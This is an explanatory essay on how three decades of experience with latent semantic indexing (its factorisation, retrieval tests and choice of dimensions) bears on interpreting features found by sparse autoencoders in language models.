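# What latent semantic indexing teaches about interpreting the features found by sparse autoencoders

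## Two ways of factoring data: word counts and neural activations

Latent semantic indexing (LSI) is a method for searching documents by subject rather than by exact wording. Researchers at Bell Communications Research and two universities developed it at the end of the 1980s. *Indexing by Latent Semantic Analysis* (Deerwester, Dumais and colleagues, 1990) is the standard account. The method starts from a table of how often each word occurs in each document and reduces it to about a hundred numbers for each word and each document. People who use the same technique outside retrieval, for instance to study how children learn vocabulary, call it latent semantic analysis (LSA).

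A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that breaks the internal state of a larger one into parts. Since 2023, researchers have trained SAEs on language models, the programs behind chatbots, hoping to find units that a person can recognise and name. An SAE has thousands or millions of units.

LSI and SAEs both factor a table of numbers. People had been using and criticising LSI for three decades before the first language-model SAEs appeared. How much of that experience applies to SAEs depends on exactly where the two methods agree.

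### Rebuilding data from shared directions

To factor a set of data vectors is to rebuild each one as a weighted sum of directions that they all share. Suppose someone counts the words "ocean", "ship", "tree" and "leaf" in four short documents and writes the counts for each document as a row:

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&1&0&0\\4&2&0&0\\0&0&3&3\\2&1&1&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\2&0\\0&3\\1&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2&1&0&0\\0&0&1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

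The table on the left holds the data. The table on the far right holds two shared directions, one with two parts "ocean" to one part "ship", the other with equal parts "tree" and "leaf". The middle table holds the weights. The second document is twice the first direction, and the fourth is the sum of the two directions. In general, X ≈ (weights)(directions). A factor is one learned component of this product, consisting of a direction and its weights. A data vector's code is its list of weights.

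Real data never fit this neatly. A fifth document with counts (3, 1, 0, 0) is not a multiple of the first direction. A weight of 1.4 comes closest, giving (2.8, 1.4, 0, 0) and leaving errors of 0.2 and −0.4. LSI and SAEs are both fitted to keep the sum of such squared errors small (a "least-squares" fit). Most of the differences between them come from the other requirements they place on the weights and directions.

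### Word counts

LSI works on a term-document matrix, which is the toy table with its rows and columns swapped. Each row is a word, each column is a document, and each cell holds a count. Users normally weight the counts so that a word spread evenly over the collection matters less than one concentrated in a few documents. Landauer and Dumais (1997), in *A Solution to Plato's Problem*, built such a matrix from samples of 30,473 encyclopedia articles, with a row for each of 60,768 distinct words. The samples averaged 151 words, so nearly every cell in a typical column is zero.

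The factoring step is a truncated singular value decomposition (SVD). The full decomposition writes the matrix as X = TSD′. Each column of T is a direction over the words, each column of D is the matching pattern over the documents, and S holds one singular value per factor, which measures how much of the matrix that factor accounts for. The directions are all at right angles to one another. Truncation keeps only the k factors with the largest singular values. The resulting matrix is as close to X, in the least-squares sense, as any matrix built from k factors can be.

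On the toy table (the four original documents), the SVD gives a first direction of roughly (0.86, 0.43, 0.20, 0.20) and a second of (−0.25, −0.12, 0.68, 0.68). The first direction alone accounts for 62% of the sum of squared counts, and the two together account for all of it. Both directions mix sea words with tree words because the fourth document uses both. The tidy hand-picked pair fits the table just as well.

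Deerwester and colleagues used between 50 and 100 factors and described them, "roughly speaking", as artificial concepts, but did not try to interpret them individually. Landauer and Dumais kept around 300. The resulting codes are dense, meaning that almost every document has some nonzero weight on almost every factor. Even a query of two or three words, whose original vector is nearly all zeros, becomes dense after the reduction, which makes searching slower, according to the information-retrieval textbook that Stanford NLP hosts online.

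### Activations and superposition

An SAE's data come from inside a language model. The model processes text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each layer it computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token. A single coordinate of that vector is called a neuron, at least in layers where individual coordinates have their own roles.

Interpreting a model by writing down what each neuron responds to mostly fails, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated kinds of input. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

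Researchers would rather find features, which are properties that the language model supposedly represents. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) defines a feature as any function that assigns a number to a piece of text, such as whether it is a question or how positive its tone is. On this definition, features exist independently of any model. The linear representation hypothesis is that the model stores each feature as a fixed direction, and that an activation is the sum of those directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature in the text. This has the same form as the toy factorisation, but the hypothesis also describes how the language model builds its activations, whereas nobody supposes that an author composes a document by adding up directions.

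A space of d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to one another. The superposition hypothesis is that models store many more than d features by letting their directions overlap. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed that small networks can learn to do this. They trained networks to compress a list of artificial features into fewer numbers and then recover the list. With 20 features and 5 numbers, a purely linear network kept the five most important features and dropped the rest, much as a truncated SVD would. They then added a ReLU, a nonlinear step that sets negative numbers to zero, at the output. When the features were sparse (each usually absent), this network stored more than five of them, in overlapping directions.

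Five features represented by directions spaced evenly around a circle show why sparsity matters. Neighbours are 72 degrees apart, so a feature active at strength 1 also registers at about 0.31 along each of its neighbours and at −0.81 along the other two directions. A readout that subtracts 0.31 and then applies a ReLU removes this interference, leaving 0.69 on the correct feature and 0 on the rest. But if two features that are not neighbours are both active at strength 1, their sum points exactly along the feature between them. The same readout is then positive for that inactive feature and 0 for the two active ones. Superposition causes little error as long as such collisions are rare.

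High-dimensional spaces can hold far more features than a circle can. Garg and colleagues proved that if at most k of m features are active at once, on the order of k² log m dimensions are enough for a linear probe to read off each feature to within a small error. Because this depends only on the logarithm of m, the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions for a fixed k. Doubling k, however, roughly quadruples the dimensions needed. A more complex, nonlinear decoder can recover the features from about k log(m/k) dimensions.

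Models could therefore use superposition on a large scale, but whether they do is less settled. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, a 2025 paper on why larger models perform better, reports that language models show strong superposition and quantitatively match the predictions of its toy model. But Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, still class superposition as a hypothesis for large models. Polysemantic neurons are weak evidence for it, since they can arise without it. Bricken and colleagues give an example with one neuron that is either on or off and four mutually exclusive features, each with a different correct next word. The model's average prediction loss is about 0.8 if the neuron fires for only one feature, but about 0.7 if it fires for either of two. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron even though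 nothing is in superposition. The success of SAEs would not settle the matter either because, as Barez and colleagues note, such methods can find interpretable directions even where there is no superposition.

### The sparse autoencoder

If activations are sums of many overlapping directions with few in use at a time, then the way to take them apart is to look for a factorisation with those properties. Bricken and colleagues say of their own decomposition that it is "just a linear matrix factorization" of a familiar kind. The SAE finds it with two steps:

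$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here x is an activation with d numbers. The encoder, on the left, multiplies x by a matrix, adds a constant vector and applies a nonlinear function σ to give a code z with m numbers. The decoder, on the right, sums the columns of W_dec, weighted by the entries of z, and adds another constant vector to give x̂, the reconstruction of x. The columns of W_dec are the shared directions, and together they form a dictionary, which is overcomplete when m is larger than d, as it usually is here. One entry of z together with its column is a latent. A latent is something the SAE has learned, and it may or may not match a feature, which is something the language model is supposed to represent.

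With more directions than dimensions, there are endless ways to rebuild any given activation, so the training has to favour codes that are mostly zeros. The original recipe uses a ReLU for σ and adds a penalty to the squared error:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_1$$

The second term, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the absolute values in the code, and λ sets its weight. A latent is now active only if it reduces the error by more than it adds to the penalty. The penalty also causes shrinkage, which makes the value of every active latent slightly too low. For a single latent with a direction of length 1 and a true strength of a, the value of z that minimises (a − z)² + λz is a − λ/2, so when λ is 0.2, a true strength of 1 comes out as 0.9.

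Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, avoided this by dropping the L1 penalty and using σ to enforce sparsity instead. Their TopK function keeps the k largest entries of the code and sets all others to zero, so the basic loss is just the squared error. They found that it rebuilt activations more accurately than the ReLU version at the same sparsity. This k is the number of latents active on one input, whereas LSI's k is the total number of factors. Sparsity is measured by L0, the average number of latents active on one input. One can choose L0 directly in a TopK autoencoder, but in the ReLU version one has to adjust λ until L0 reaches the desired value. A third design, JumpReLU, gives each latent its own learned threshold, so the number of active latents can vary from token to token.

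Dictionary sizes vary widely. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 directions on activations from a layer of 512 neurons. Gao and colleagues trained one with 16 million latents on OpenAI's GPT-4. For the smallest model in a more recent set, *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 latents, with an L0 of 80 or 160.

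The encoder is just a single matrix multiplication and a threshold, although better algorithms for finding sparse codes exist. Bricken and colleagues tried several of those and gave two reasons for choosing the simpler network. It can handle billions of data points, and a stronger algorithm might find features that the language model itself cannot access, since the model's own layers are about as simple as the encoder.

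A topic model, a later relative of LSI, treats a document as a mixture of themes, each with its own distribution of words. Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models*, replaced the words with directions, so that a vector is the sum of many small contributions from different themes plus random noise. Under certain assumptions, including that the themes' contributions are independent, the most probable weights for a vector are those that minimise squared error plus an L1 penalty, which is the SAE's loss. They take this to mean that latents are themes in the data and should not be expected to work as separate controls on the model. The derivation shows that the loss can be interpreted this way, but it can't show that activations actually arise by such a process.

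### The two methods side by side

Landauer and Dumais described LSA as a neural network with three layers. One outer layer has a node for every word, the other has a node for every passage of text, and the middle layer has several hundred nodes, each connected to every node in both outer layers. Fitting the network means finding the best number of middle nodes, then setting the connections so that activating a passage activates the words it contains as accurately as possible, and vice versa. The pattern across the middle layer encodes the word or passage, and the network is entirely linear.

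A few changes turn this network into an SAE. If it is trained to take in activations and return the same activations, it becomes an ordinary autoencoder. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) notes that the narrow middle layer of an autoencoder works much like principal component analysis (PCA). PCA is an SVD of data with the average subtracted. An SAE also makes the middle layer wider than the input. A linear network with a layer that wide could copy its input perfectly without learning anything about it, so an SAE relies on a nonlinearity and a pressure towards sparse codes to limit copying, as the narrow layer did before.

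| | Latent semantic indexing | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Weighted word counts, one column per document | Activations from a language model, usually one vector per token |
| Number of factors | Far fewer than the dimensions of the data: about 50 to 300, for thousands of words or more | Usually more than the dimensions of the data: thousands to millions |
| Constraint | Factors at right angles; only the k largest kept | Few latents active on any one input |
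| Nonlinearity | None | ReLU, TopK or JumpReLU in the encoder; the decoder is linear |
| Code for one item | Dense, with positive and negative weights | Sparse, with weights that are zero or positive |
| What people do with the result | Compare whole codes, for example a query's with a document's | Inspect and label single latents; change them and watch the model's output |

Dense and sparse factorisations differ in how well they fit the same data. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares PCA with TopK sparse autoencoders on nine language models, allowing each method 64 coefficients per activation and setting aside the first principal component. On Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, PCA with the same 64 directions for every token left 69% of the variance unexplained. Choosing the best 64 principal components for each token reduced this to 59%, while the SAE left 25%. The order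 was the same on all nine models. Some of the SAE's advantage comes from having more directions to choose from in its overcomplete dictionary, and a close fit does not guarantee that any single latent is meaningful.

Deerwester and colleagues, who invented LSI, regarded word counts as unreliable evidence of what a document is about, because an author who writes "car" might as easily have written "automobile". They therefore did not want a close fit to the counts, and hoped that discarding factors would remove some of the noise. What an SAE discards is more worrying, because an activation is the exact state of a program in the middle of a computation, and the program may go on to use whatever the reconstruction leaves out. But a program can be run again, which allows experiments that are impossible on a finished collection of documents. For example, someone who suspects that a latent stands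 for Korean text can turn it up or down and see what the model writes next.

Users of either method face four questions. The first is how many factors to use. LSI used a few hundred, while SAEs can use millions. The second is which axes the factors should lie along, since rotating LSI's factors (changing the axes within the space they span) leaves the fit exactly as good as before. A factorisation is identifiable if the data and the method's assumptions determine it, apart from trivial changes of order, sign and scale. For SAEs, one practical check is seed stability, the degree to which training runs that differ only in their random starting values produce the same latents. The third question is what names fairly describe the factors, when a label is only a few words and a factor may respond to thousands of different inputs. The fourth is what tests would distinguish a useful factor from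 one that merely looks meaningful.

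## How latent semantic indexing worked, and why its factors were left unnamed

LSI's inventors wanted to rank documents by their relevance to a query. To do that they had to choose how many factors to keep, but they never had to say what any factor meant.

Latent semantic indexing was developed because people search with different words from the ones authors write. According to Deerwester and colleagues, two people naming a well-known object choose the same main keyword less than 20% of the time. A search for exact words therefore misses many relevant documents that use synonyms, which lowers its recall (the share of all relevant documents that it returns). Because most words have several meanings, it also returns irrelevant documents, which lowers its precision (the share of returned documents that are relevant).

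Deerwester and colleagues treated the mismatch between the words in queries and the words in documents as a problem of unreliable data. Suppose that "access" and "retrieval" each occur in 100 documents, and that 95 of the documents containing "access" also contain "retrieval". The other five probably lack "retrieval" only because of their wording, and someone searching for "retrieval" would probably want them too. Factoring the term-document matrix with singular value decomposition (SVD) estimates such missing associations for all the words at once. The researchers also considered sorting documents into a hierarchy of clusters, but a hierarchy can't put one document in two unrelated groups. SVD had no such restriction. It also placed words and documents in the same space, and computers of the time could run it on thousands of documents.

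### From counts to a ranking

Latent semantic indexing starts with word counts for each document. In their tests, Deerwester and colleagues counted every word that occurred in more than one document, except for 439 very common words, and ignored word order. They left the counts unweighted to see what the factorisation could do alone. Weighting later became standard. In the review *Latent Semantic Analysis* (2004), Dumais, one of the method's inventors, recommends replacing each count f with log(f + 1), then reducing the weight of words that occur in many documents. After the logarithm, ten occurrences of a word in a document count about three and a half times as much as one.

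The second step is to decompose X as TSD′ and keep only the k largest singular values. Each word then has a row of k numbers in T, and each document has a row of k numbers in D.

A query has no row in D, since it was not in the collection. LSI treats it as a very short document. If X_q is the query's column of word counts, its position is

$$D_q = X_q'\,T\,S^{-1}$$

The formula adds up the rows of T for the words in the query, then divides each of the k totals by the singular value of its factor. Because the columns of T have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, applying the formula to an existing document's column of X returns exactly that document's row of D, which is its known position. The same formula can place new documents without repeating the decomposition, a method called folding-in.

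In the last step, the system multiplies each coordinate of the query and document vectors by its factor's singular value, so that factors accounting for more of the matrix have more influence. It then computes the cosine of the angle between the query vector and each document vector. The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The system lists the documents from the highest cosine down.

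### Nine titles

Deerwester and colleagues illustrated the method with the titles of nine technical memoranda. Five are about human-computer interaction (c1 to c5) and four are about graph theory, the mathematics of networks (m1 to m4). The matrix has a row for each of the 12 words that occur in more than one title and a column for each title. Its three largest singular values are 3.34, 2.54 and 2.35, and its smallest is 0.36. Deerwester and colleagues kept the first two factors, which account for 57% of the sum of squared counts.

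The query is "human computer interaction". None of the titles contains "interaction", so the calculation uses only "human" and "computer". Their rows in T are (0.22, −0.11) and (0.24, 0.04), which sum to (0.46, −0.07). Dividing by the singular values gives D_q = (0.14, −0.03). The comparison multiplies by the singular values again, which returns (0.46, −0.07). The table gives each title's position on the same scale, calculated from the rounded figures in the paper's appendix.

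| | Title | Words shared with the query | Factor 1 | Factor 2 | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c1 | Human machine interface for Lab ABC computer applications | human, computer | 0.67 | −0.15 | 1.00 |
| c2 | A survey of user opinion of computer system response time | computer | 2.04 | 0.43 | 0.94 |
| c3 | The EPS user interface management system | none | 1.54 | −0.33 | 1.00 |
| c4 | System and human system engineering testing of EPS | human | 1.80 | −0.58 | 0.99 |
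| c5 | Relation of user-perceived response time to error measurement | none | 0.94 | 0.28 | 0.90 |
| m1 | The generation of random, binary, unordered trees | none | 0.00 | 0.48 | −0.15 |
| m2 | The intersection graph of paths in trees | none | 0.03 | 1.12 | −0.12 |
| m3 | Graph minors IV: Widths of trees and well-quasi-ordering | none | 0.07 | 1.57 | −0.11 |
| m4 | Graph minors: A survey | none | 0.27 | 1.35 | 0.04 |

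A search for exact words would find c1, c2 and c4. LSI also finds c3 and c5, which share no words with the query, and it places all four graph theory titles far from the query.

In the rebuilt matrix TSD′, the count for "human" in c3 is about 0.38 (0.22 × 3.34 × 0.46 from the first factor plus 0.11 × 2.54 × 0.13 from the second), although the word does not occur in that title. In c1, which does contain "human", the rebuilt count is only 0.16. The rebuilt matrix is therefore a poor record of which words are in which titles, and the inventors intended this.

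The example is tidier than real data, because Deerwester and colleagues chose the titles and words so that two factors would be enough. The third singular value is nearly as large as the second, and keeping a third factor lowers the cosine for c5 from 0.90 to about 0.34, although c5 still ranks above every graph theory title.

### Why dropping factors connects words that never meet

The words "human" and "user" never occur in the same title, so their rows in the original matrix have a dot product of zero (the sum, over all titles, of one word's count times the other's). Truncating the matrix to two factors makes the words similar, raising the dot product to 0.94.

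The full dot product is the sum of nine contributions, one from each factor. The two largest factors contribute a total of 0.94 and the other seven contribute −0.94, so the sum is zero. Truncation drops those seven factors, which leaves a dot product of 0.94.

The large factors capture indirect association. "Human" shares a title with four other words ("interface", "computer", "system" and "EPS"), and each of those four also shares a title with "user". This is second-order co-occurrence, in which two words that may never appear together both appear with the same third word. April Kontostathis and William Pottenger used it to explain why LSI works, arguing that the similarities LSI computes between words closely follow their second-order co-occurrence. Dumais notes that in the encyclopedia she analysed with Landauer, "physician" and "doctor" never occur together in an article, but both occur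 with words such as "patient", "hospital" and "nurse", and LSI places them close together.

The co-occurrence account explains where the similarities come from, but not when they help. An ambiguous word can link two unrelated subjects. *Lessons Learned from 20 Years of Implementing LSI Applications* (Bradford, 2021) points out that first names do this on a large scale. "John" may be part of hundreds of different people's names, and ordinary LSI treats every "John" as the same word, which creates false associations among those people. To fix this, Bradford joined each full name into a single term before building the matrix, which improved the results dramatically on collections such as news articles. The co-occurrence account also gives no way to predict which collections will benefit from LSI, and the early tests showed that not all of them do.

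### The first two tests

Deerwester and colleagues tested LSI on two standard document collections that came with queries and judgments of which documents were relevant to each query. They compared it with term matching, which ranks documents by their cosine similarity to the query, using the original word counts. They scored both methods by average precision, which is precision averaged over nine levels of recall and then over all the queries.

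The first collection, MED, has 1,033 medical abstracts and 30 queries. With 100 factors, LSI had an average precision of .51, against .45 for term matching. Chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in thirty. LSI gained most at high recall, where the searcher has already found most of the relevant documents with the obvious words and is looking for the last few. At the lowest levels of recall it had no advantage.

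There are two reasons to be cautious about this result. The researchers chose 100 factors because that number worked best on these same queries. They also noted that MED seems to have been compiled by pooling the results of keyword searches for the 30 queries. The relevant documents for each query therefore probably form an unusually separate group, which suits LSI. Later work with weighted counts found a larger advantage on MED, about 30% on average according to Dumais's review, but it used the same collection, so the second problem remains.

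The second collection, CISI, has 1,460 abstracts from information science, and the researchers used 35 queries. Average precision was .11 for both LSI and term matching. SMART, an established retrieval system, reached .14. It reduced words to their stems, so that "retrieve" and "retrieval" counted as one word. LSI also reached .14 when the researchers ran it on SMART's list of terms. So stemming captured something about related words that LSI had not extracted from the counts, although LSI was designed to find such relationships. Deerwester and colleagues suspected that they had too little data. They also suggested that the abstracts were too alike, the queries too vague and the relevance judgments unreliable, but admitted that this was mostly conjecture.

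They called the two results together "modestly encouraging", which seems about right.

### One position for every word

LSI handles synonyms better than it handles words with several meanings. Each word has one row in the matrix and so gets one position in the space, however many senses it has. "Bank" is placed at a weighted average of its financial and riverside uses. If neither meaning is close to that average, the position may misrepresent both.

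The word "survey" is a mild case in the nine titles, occurring in one title about computers and one about graph theory. The titles on human-computer interaction lie at angles between −18° and 17° from the first axis, and those on graph theory between 79° and 90°. A query of only "survey" lies at 52°, between the two groups. Dumais, in *Latent Semantic Indexing (LSI) and TREC-2*, says such words sometimes seem to be "in the middle of nowhere". Other words in a query can move it towards the right subject, so the problem is worst for short queries.

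Deerwester and colleagues wanted to detect when a word had several distinct meanings and give it several points in the space, but they said they had not found a satisfactory way to do this. Bradford later did it in two passes. The first pass builds a trial space and uses clustering within it to separate the different uses of a word. The second treats each use as a separate term and builds the final space. The gain was sometimes small for ordinary vocabulary. It was most important for people's names, since a large collection may mention hundreds of people with the same name.

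SAEs do not have this fault. An activation depends on the words that come before, so "bank" after "river" and "bank" after "savings" can have quite different vectors before anyone factors them. A latent may still respond to several unrelated things, but not because every use of a word in the collection has been averaged together.

### LSI's later record

LSI's record as a search method is mixed. Much of the evidence comes from the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), a series of trials in which research groups run the same queries on the same large collections. In the first round, LSI's accuracy was about average. For the second, Dumais worked with 742,331 documents, several hundred times as many as in MED or CISI. She computed the decomposition from a random sample of about 70,000 and folded in the rest.

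On the main task, LSI's average precision was .25, against .30 for ordinary word matching on the same weighted matrix. The comparison is unfair to LSI because an error had mislabelled many documents in its official run, and the assessors never saw the corrected run. They had not judged 927 of its 5,000 top results, so these counted as irrelevant. When Dumais counted only the judged documents, LSI was slightly ahead, at .379 against .370.

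She attributed the small difference to the length of the queries, which averaged 51 different words and so already contained many of the synonyms that LSI would otherwise supply. She tested this with one-field summaries of the same queries, averaging 11 words, and LSI's advantage grew to 16%. LSI helps even more in searches across languages, where a query and a relevant document may share no words. Dumais's 2004 review describes an experiment with English and French paragraphs from Canadian parliamentary debates. Researchers built an LSI space from 900 paragraphs, each joined to its translation, then used other paragraphs in one language to search for their translations. LSI ranked the correct translation first 98.4% of the time, compared with 48.6% for word matching.

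Other results were worse for LSI. The same review mentions a study of the sixth TREC collection that found no advantage over word matching, and concludes that the reasons for LSI's inconsistency "are not clear". In *Sparse Matrix Factorization*, written for the 2009 TREC trials, Moulding, Kontostathis and Spiteri show plain word matching beating LSI on two standard collections, even when LSI used hundreds of factors on one of them. They also describe a compromise that takes 80% of a document's score from word matching and 20% from an LSI space with only ten factors. In Kontostathis's earlier tests, this compromise beat word matching by 12% on average and beat ordinary LSI on every collection except two small ones. One of those two was MED, so LSI was first tested on one of its best collections. Atreya and Elkan (2010) also reached a negative verdict in *Latent semantic indexing (LSI) fails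 for TREC collections*.

Bradford's account is much more positive. It covers 63 projects between 1999 and 2019, the largest with hundreds of millions of documents. Companies and government agencies used LSI to match résumés with jobs, analyse patents and look for fraud. Bradford says it also became the dominant method for searching documents in legal disputes. In a review of more than 100 studies, he found that LSI did at least as well as people in 56% of comparisons, on tasks ranging from matching synonyms to psychological assessment.

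Bradford took part in all 63 projects, though, and mostly does not compare LSI with rival search methods on the same queries, so the projects' usefulness to customers is little evidence that LSI was the best method available. The projects also added a good deal to the original method, including the treatment of names and phrases, so it is hard to say how much of their success was due to the factorisation.

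### Factors without names

None of this work depended on knowing what a factor meant. The inventors wrote, "We make no attempt to interpret the underlying factors, nor to 'rotate' them", and Dumais repeated the point almost word for word in her TREC paper. Some earlier researchers had interpreted their factors. Borko and Bernick, for example, kept 21 factors in 1963 because they could interpret them.

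Deerwester and colleagues were just as careful with the word "semantic". In a footnote they said that by "semantic structure" they meant "only the correlation structure in the way in which individual words appear in documents". On this definition, two words are semantically close if they have similar patterns of use, whether or not the SVD has discovered a concept that they share.

Documents can be ranked without naming the factors, because ranking depends only on the angles between whole codes. In the nine-title example, the query lies at −8.7° from the first axis and c5 at 16.6°, a gap of 25.3°. Turning both axes by 30° puts the same points at 21.3° and 46.6°. Every coordinate has changed, so any description of what the axes stood for would have to change too. But the gap is still 25.3° and its cosine is still 0.90, so the list of results is the same. Choosing axes that people could understand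 would therefore not change which documents are retrieved.

Even in this example, where the data were chosen to come out neatly, the second factor is hard to name. "System" and "user" have the largest weights on the first factor, and "graph" and "trees" on the second, which suggest the labels "human-computer interaction" and "graph theory". But "system", "EPS" and "human" have negative weights on the second factor, so it could stand for graph theory or for graph theory as opposed to systems engineering. The retrieval results would be the same either way, so they can't show which label is right.

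The tests above measured what LSI's factors did together, so LSI's successes are not evidence that each factor was meaningful on its own. Similarly, a good score on a task that uses an SAE's whole code would not justify the label on any single latent. Bradford suggests in a footnote that the axes of an LSI space generally relate closely to concepts "or mixtures of such", but it is hard to think of an axis that could not be described as a mixture of concepts.

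Leaving the factors unnamed did make strange results hard to explain. When Dumais examined irrelevant documents that LSI had ranked highly, most had an understandable fault, such as being on the right subject but failing a specific condition in the query. For about 20% of them, she could not tell why LSI had returned them. Bradford's users also found such results disconcerting, but he thought they were often the most important ones because they could reveal something the user had not understood. Some of his systems helped by highlighting the terms and passages in a document that were closest in meaning to the query, so users could find an explanation in the document's own words without interpreting a factor.

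## How many dimensions latent semantic indexing needed

LSI users must choose how many factors, k, to keep. If k is too small, words and documents with different meanings end up in the same place. If it is too large, the results again depend on which synonym an author happened to use.

For the nine titles about human-computer interaction and graph theory, two factors avoid the problems of using too few or too many. With one factor, every title has a single positive coordinate, so all nine, including the four about graph theory, have a cosine of exactly 1 with the query "human computer interaction". With all nine factors, the two relevant titles that share no words with the query have a cosine of 0 with it, as in exact word matching.

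Landauer and Dumais used a story about two people on the telephone to explain why limiting the number of dimensions can help. Jack can see three houses and estimates that A is 5 units from both B and C, and that B and C are 8 units apart. Jill draws them as a triangle. Then Jack mentions that all three are on one straight road. The two shorter distances must therefore add up to the longest, so Jill changes her figures to 4.5, 4.5 and 9. Knowing the number of dimensions lets her use each estimate to correct the others. But if the road were curved, forcing the houses onto a straight line would make the estimates worse. In LSA the word counts are the rough estimates and k is the number of dimensions, but the right k isn't known in advance.

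### Rules based on singular values

Factor analysis, an older relative of LSI, already had rules for choosing k from the singular values alone. If these are σ₁, σ₂ and so on down to σᵣ, from largest to smallest, and X_k is the matrix rebuilt from the first k factors, the sum of squared errors is

$$\lVert X-X_k\rVert^2=\sigma_{k+1}^2+\dots+\sigma_r^2$$

One rule is to add factors until they account for a chosen share of the variance, say 80%. (For word counts, "variance" means the sum of squared entries.) Another rule uses a scree plot, a graph of the singular values in order. The user looks for a sharp drop and discards the factors after it.

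Deerwester and colleagues picked the nine titles so that two factors would be enough, but neither rule gives two. The singular values are 3.34, 2.54, 2.35, 1.64, 1.50, 1.31, 0.85, 0.56 and 0.36. Keeping 80% of the variance requires four factors, and keeping 90% requires five. The two largest drops come after the first and third values, so a scree plot suggests keeping one factor or three.

Valle-Lisboa and Mizraji, in *The uncovering of hidden structures by Latent Semantic Analysis*, built a worse case from the titles of 25 scientific articles. Five were about Brownian motion (the random jiggling of small particles), eight about a class of proteins and twelve about neural networks. They deleted the words that different groups shared, which left three separate topics. The three factors that stand for these topics have the first, second and fifth largest singular values, so keeping the top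 three factors loses Brownian motion altogether, and no query can retrieve those articles. Keeping the top five brings them back, but gives some pairs of articles on the same topic a negative similarity. Keeping only the first, second and fifth gives any two articles on the same topic a cosine of 1, and any two on different topics a cosine of 0.

This happens because a singular value measures how much of the table a pattern accounts for, and large topics contain more than one pattern. For example, the articles on neural networks differ from one another, and a factor that captures those differences can account for more of the table than the main factor of a small topic.

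Valle-Lisboa and Mizraji also made 19 randomized versions of the collection by scattering the words over the 25 titles, keeping each word's total count the same. The topics disappeared, but the singular values hardly changed, so in this example nobody could tell from the singular values whether there were any topics. With only 21 words, there was little room for a difference to show, and a larger collection might show a clearer one. But a larger collection can still contain small topics, and their factors can still rank low.

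### Trying different values

Instead of using these rules, Deerwester and colleagues tried several values of k and kept the one that gave the best retrieval, because they cared about "what works best" rather than how much variance the factors reproduced.

Trying different numbers of factors, k, takes little computation because SVD solutions are nested, so the 10-factor solution is just the first 10 coordinates of the 100-factor solution. For example, adding a third factor to the two-factor solution for the nine titles gives the query a third coordinate of about 0.13 and title c5 one of about −1.20. Their first two coordinates stay the same, but the cosine between them falls from 0.90 to 0.34. Changing k can therefore change the similarities a great deal without changing the factors already found. A larger sparse autoencoder, by contrast, may not keep the features found by a smaller one.

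Bradford relied on nesting in his commercial projects. He built one space with more dimensions than he expected to need, then tested smaller values on a small set of examples from the application. Other settings took more work to test. For example, he had to run a new decomposition each time he changed how often a word had to occur to get a row in the matrix.

On MED, a collection of medical abstracts, Deerwester and colleagues found that average precision rose from .25 with 10 factors to .52 with 100. They tried nothing above 100, so their curve doesn't reach a peak. Precision must fall again somewhere above 100, though, because keeping every factor ranks the documents exactly as term matching does, and term matching scored .45 on MED. With only 10 factors, LSI did much worse than term matching.

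Earlier attempts to apply factor analysis to document retrieval or classification had used 7, 13 and 21 dimensions, with some disappointing results. Deerwester and colleagues improved precision on MED by more than 50% by going beyond that range, and suspected that the older systems had kept too few factors. Borko and Bernick had kept the 21 factors they could interpret, but there may be many more useful factors than ones that are easy to name.

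### The synonym test

The best-known experiment on k used vocabulary questions instead of document retrieval. Landauer and Dumais used their LSA space, built from 30,473 encyclopedia articles, to answer 80 questions from the Test of English as a Foreign Language (TOEFL). The task in each question is to pick which of four alternatives is closest in meaning to a given word. The program chose the alternative whose vector had the highest cosine with the given word's vector. In six cases the encyclopedia lacked the given word, the right answer or both, and the program received a quarter of a point, the expected score from guessing.

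With about 300 dimensions, latent semantic indexing scored 51.5 out of 80, or 64.4%. Applicants to American colleges from non-English-speaking countries averaged 51.6 on the same questions.

Someone guessing at random would get 25%. To correct for this, Landauer and Dumais subtracted 25 percentage points from each score and divided the result by 0.75, which turns 64.4% into 52.5%. The last column of the table shows the approximate number of right answers, calculated from each corrected score.

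| Dimensions kept | Score corrected for guessing | Right answers out of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or 3 | 13% | 28 |
| Broad region around 300 | 45–53% | 47–52 |
| All (no reduction) | 16% | 30 |

Reducing the dimensions made a large difference, since the unreduced matrix did only slightly better than one reduced to two or three dimensions. The exact number of dimensions mattered much less. Scores in the region around 300 differed by about five questions, and Landauer and Dumais could not explain a dip at 200.

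Computing limits also kept them from testing anything between 1,050 dimensions and the full 30,473, but they did check that scores had begun to decline before that gap. Leaving out the score at 300 dimensions, they fitted one curve to the scores below 300 and another to the scores above 300, up to 1,050. The first curve rose and the second fell, and neither trend was likely to be due to chance.

### Was 300 the dimensionality of meaning?

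Landauer and Dumais thought the peak reflected something about how people represent meaning. Suppose a speaker's knowledge of words is like a space with a certain number of dimensions, and the speaker tends to use nearby words together. A listener who tries to reconstruct the space from what the speaker says will do best with the same number of dimensions, just as Jill does best by putting the houses on a line. On this view, the best k is roughly the number of dimensions in the source.

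They admitted that choosing the number of dimensions after seeing the scores takes "some advantage of chance". But they argued that one number should be much better than the others only if a mechanism like theirs was at work.

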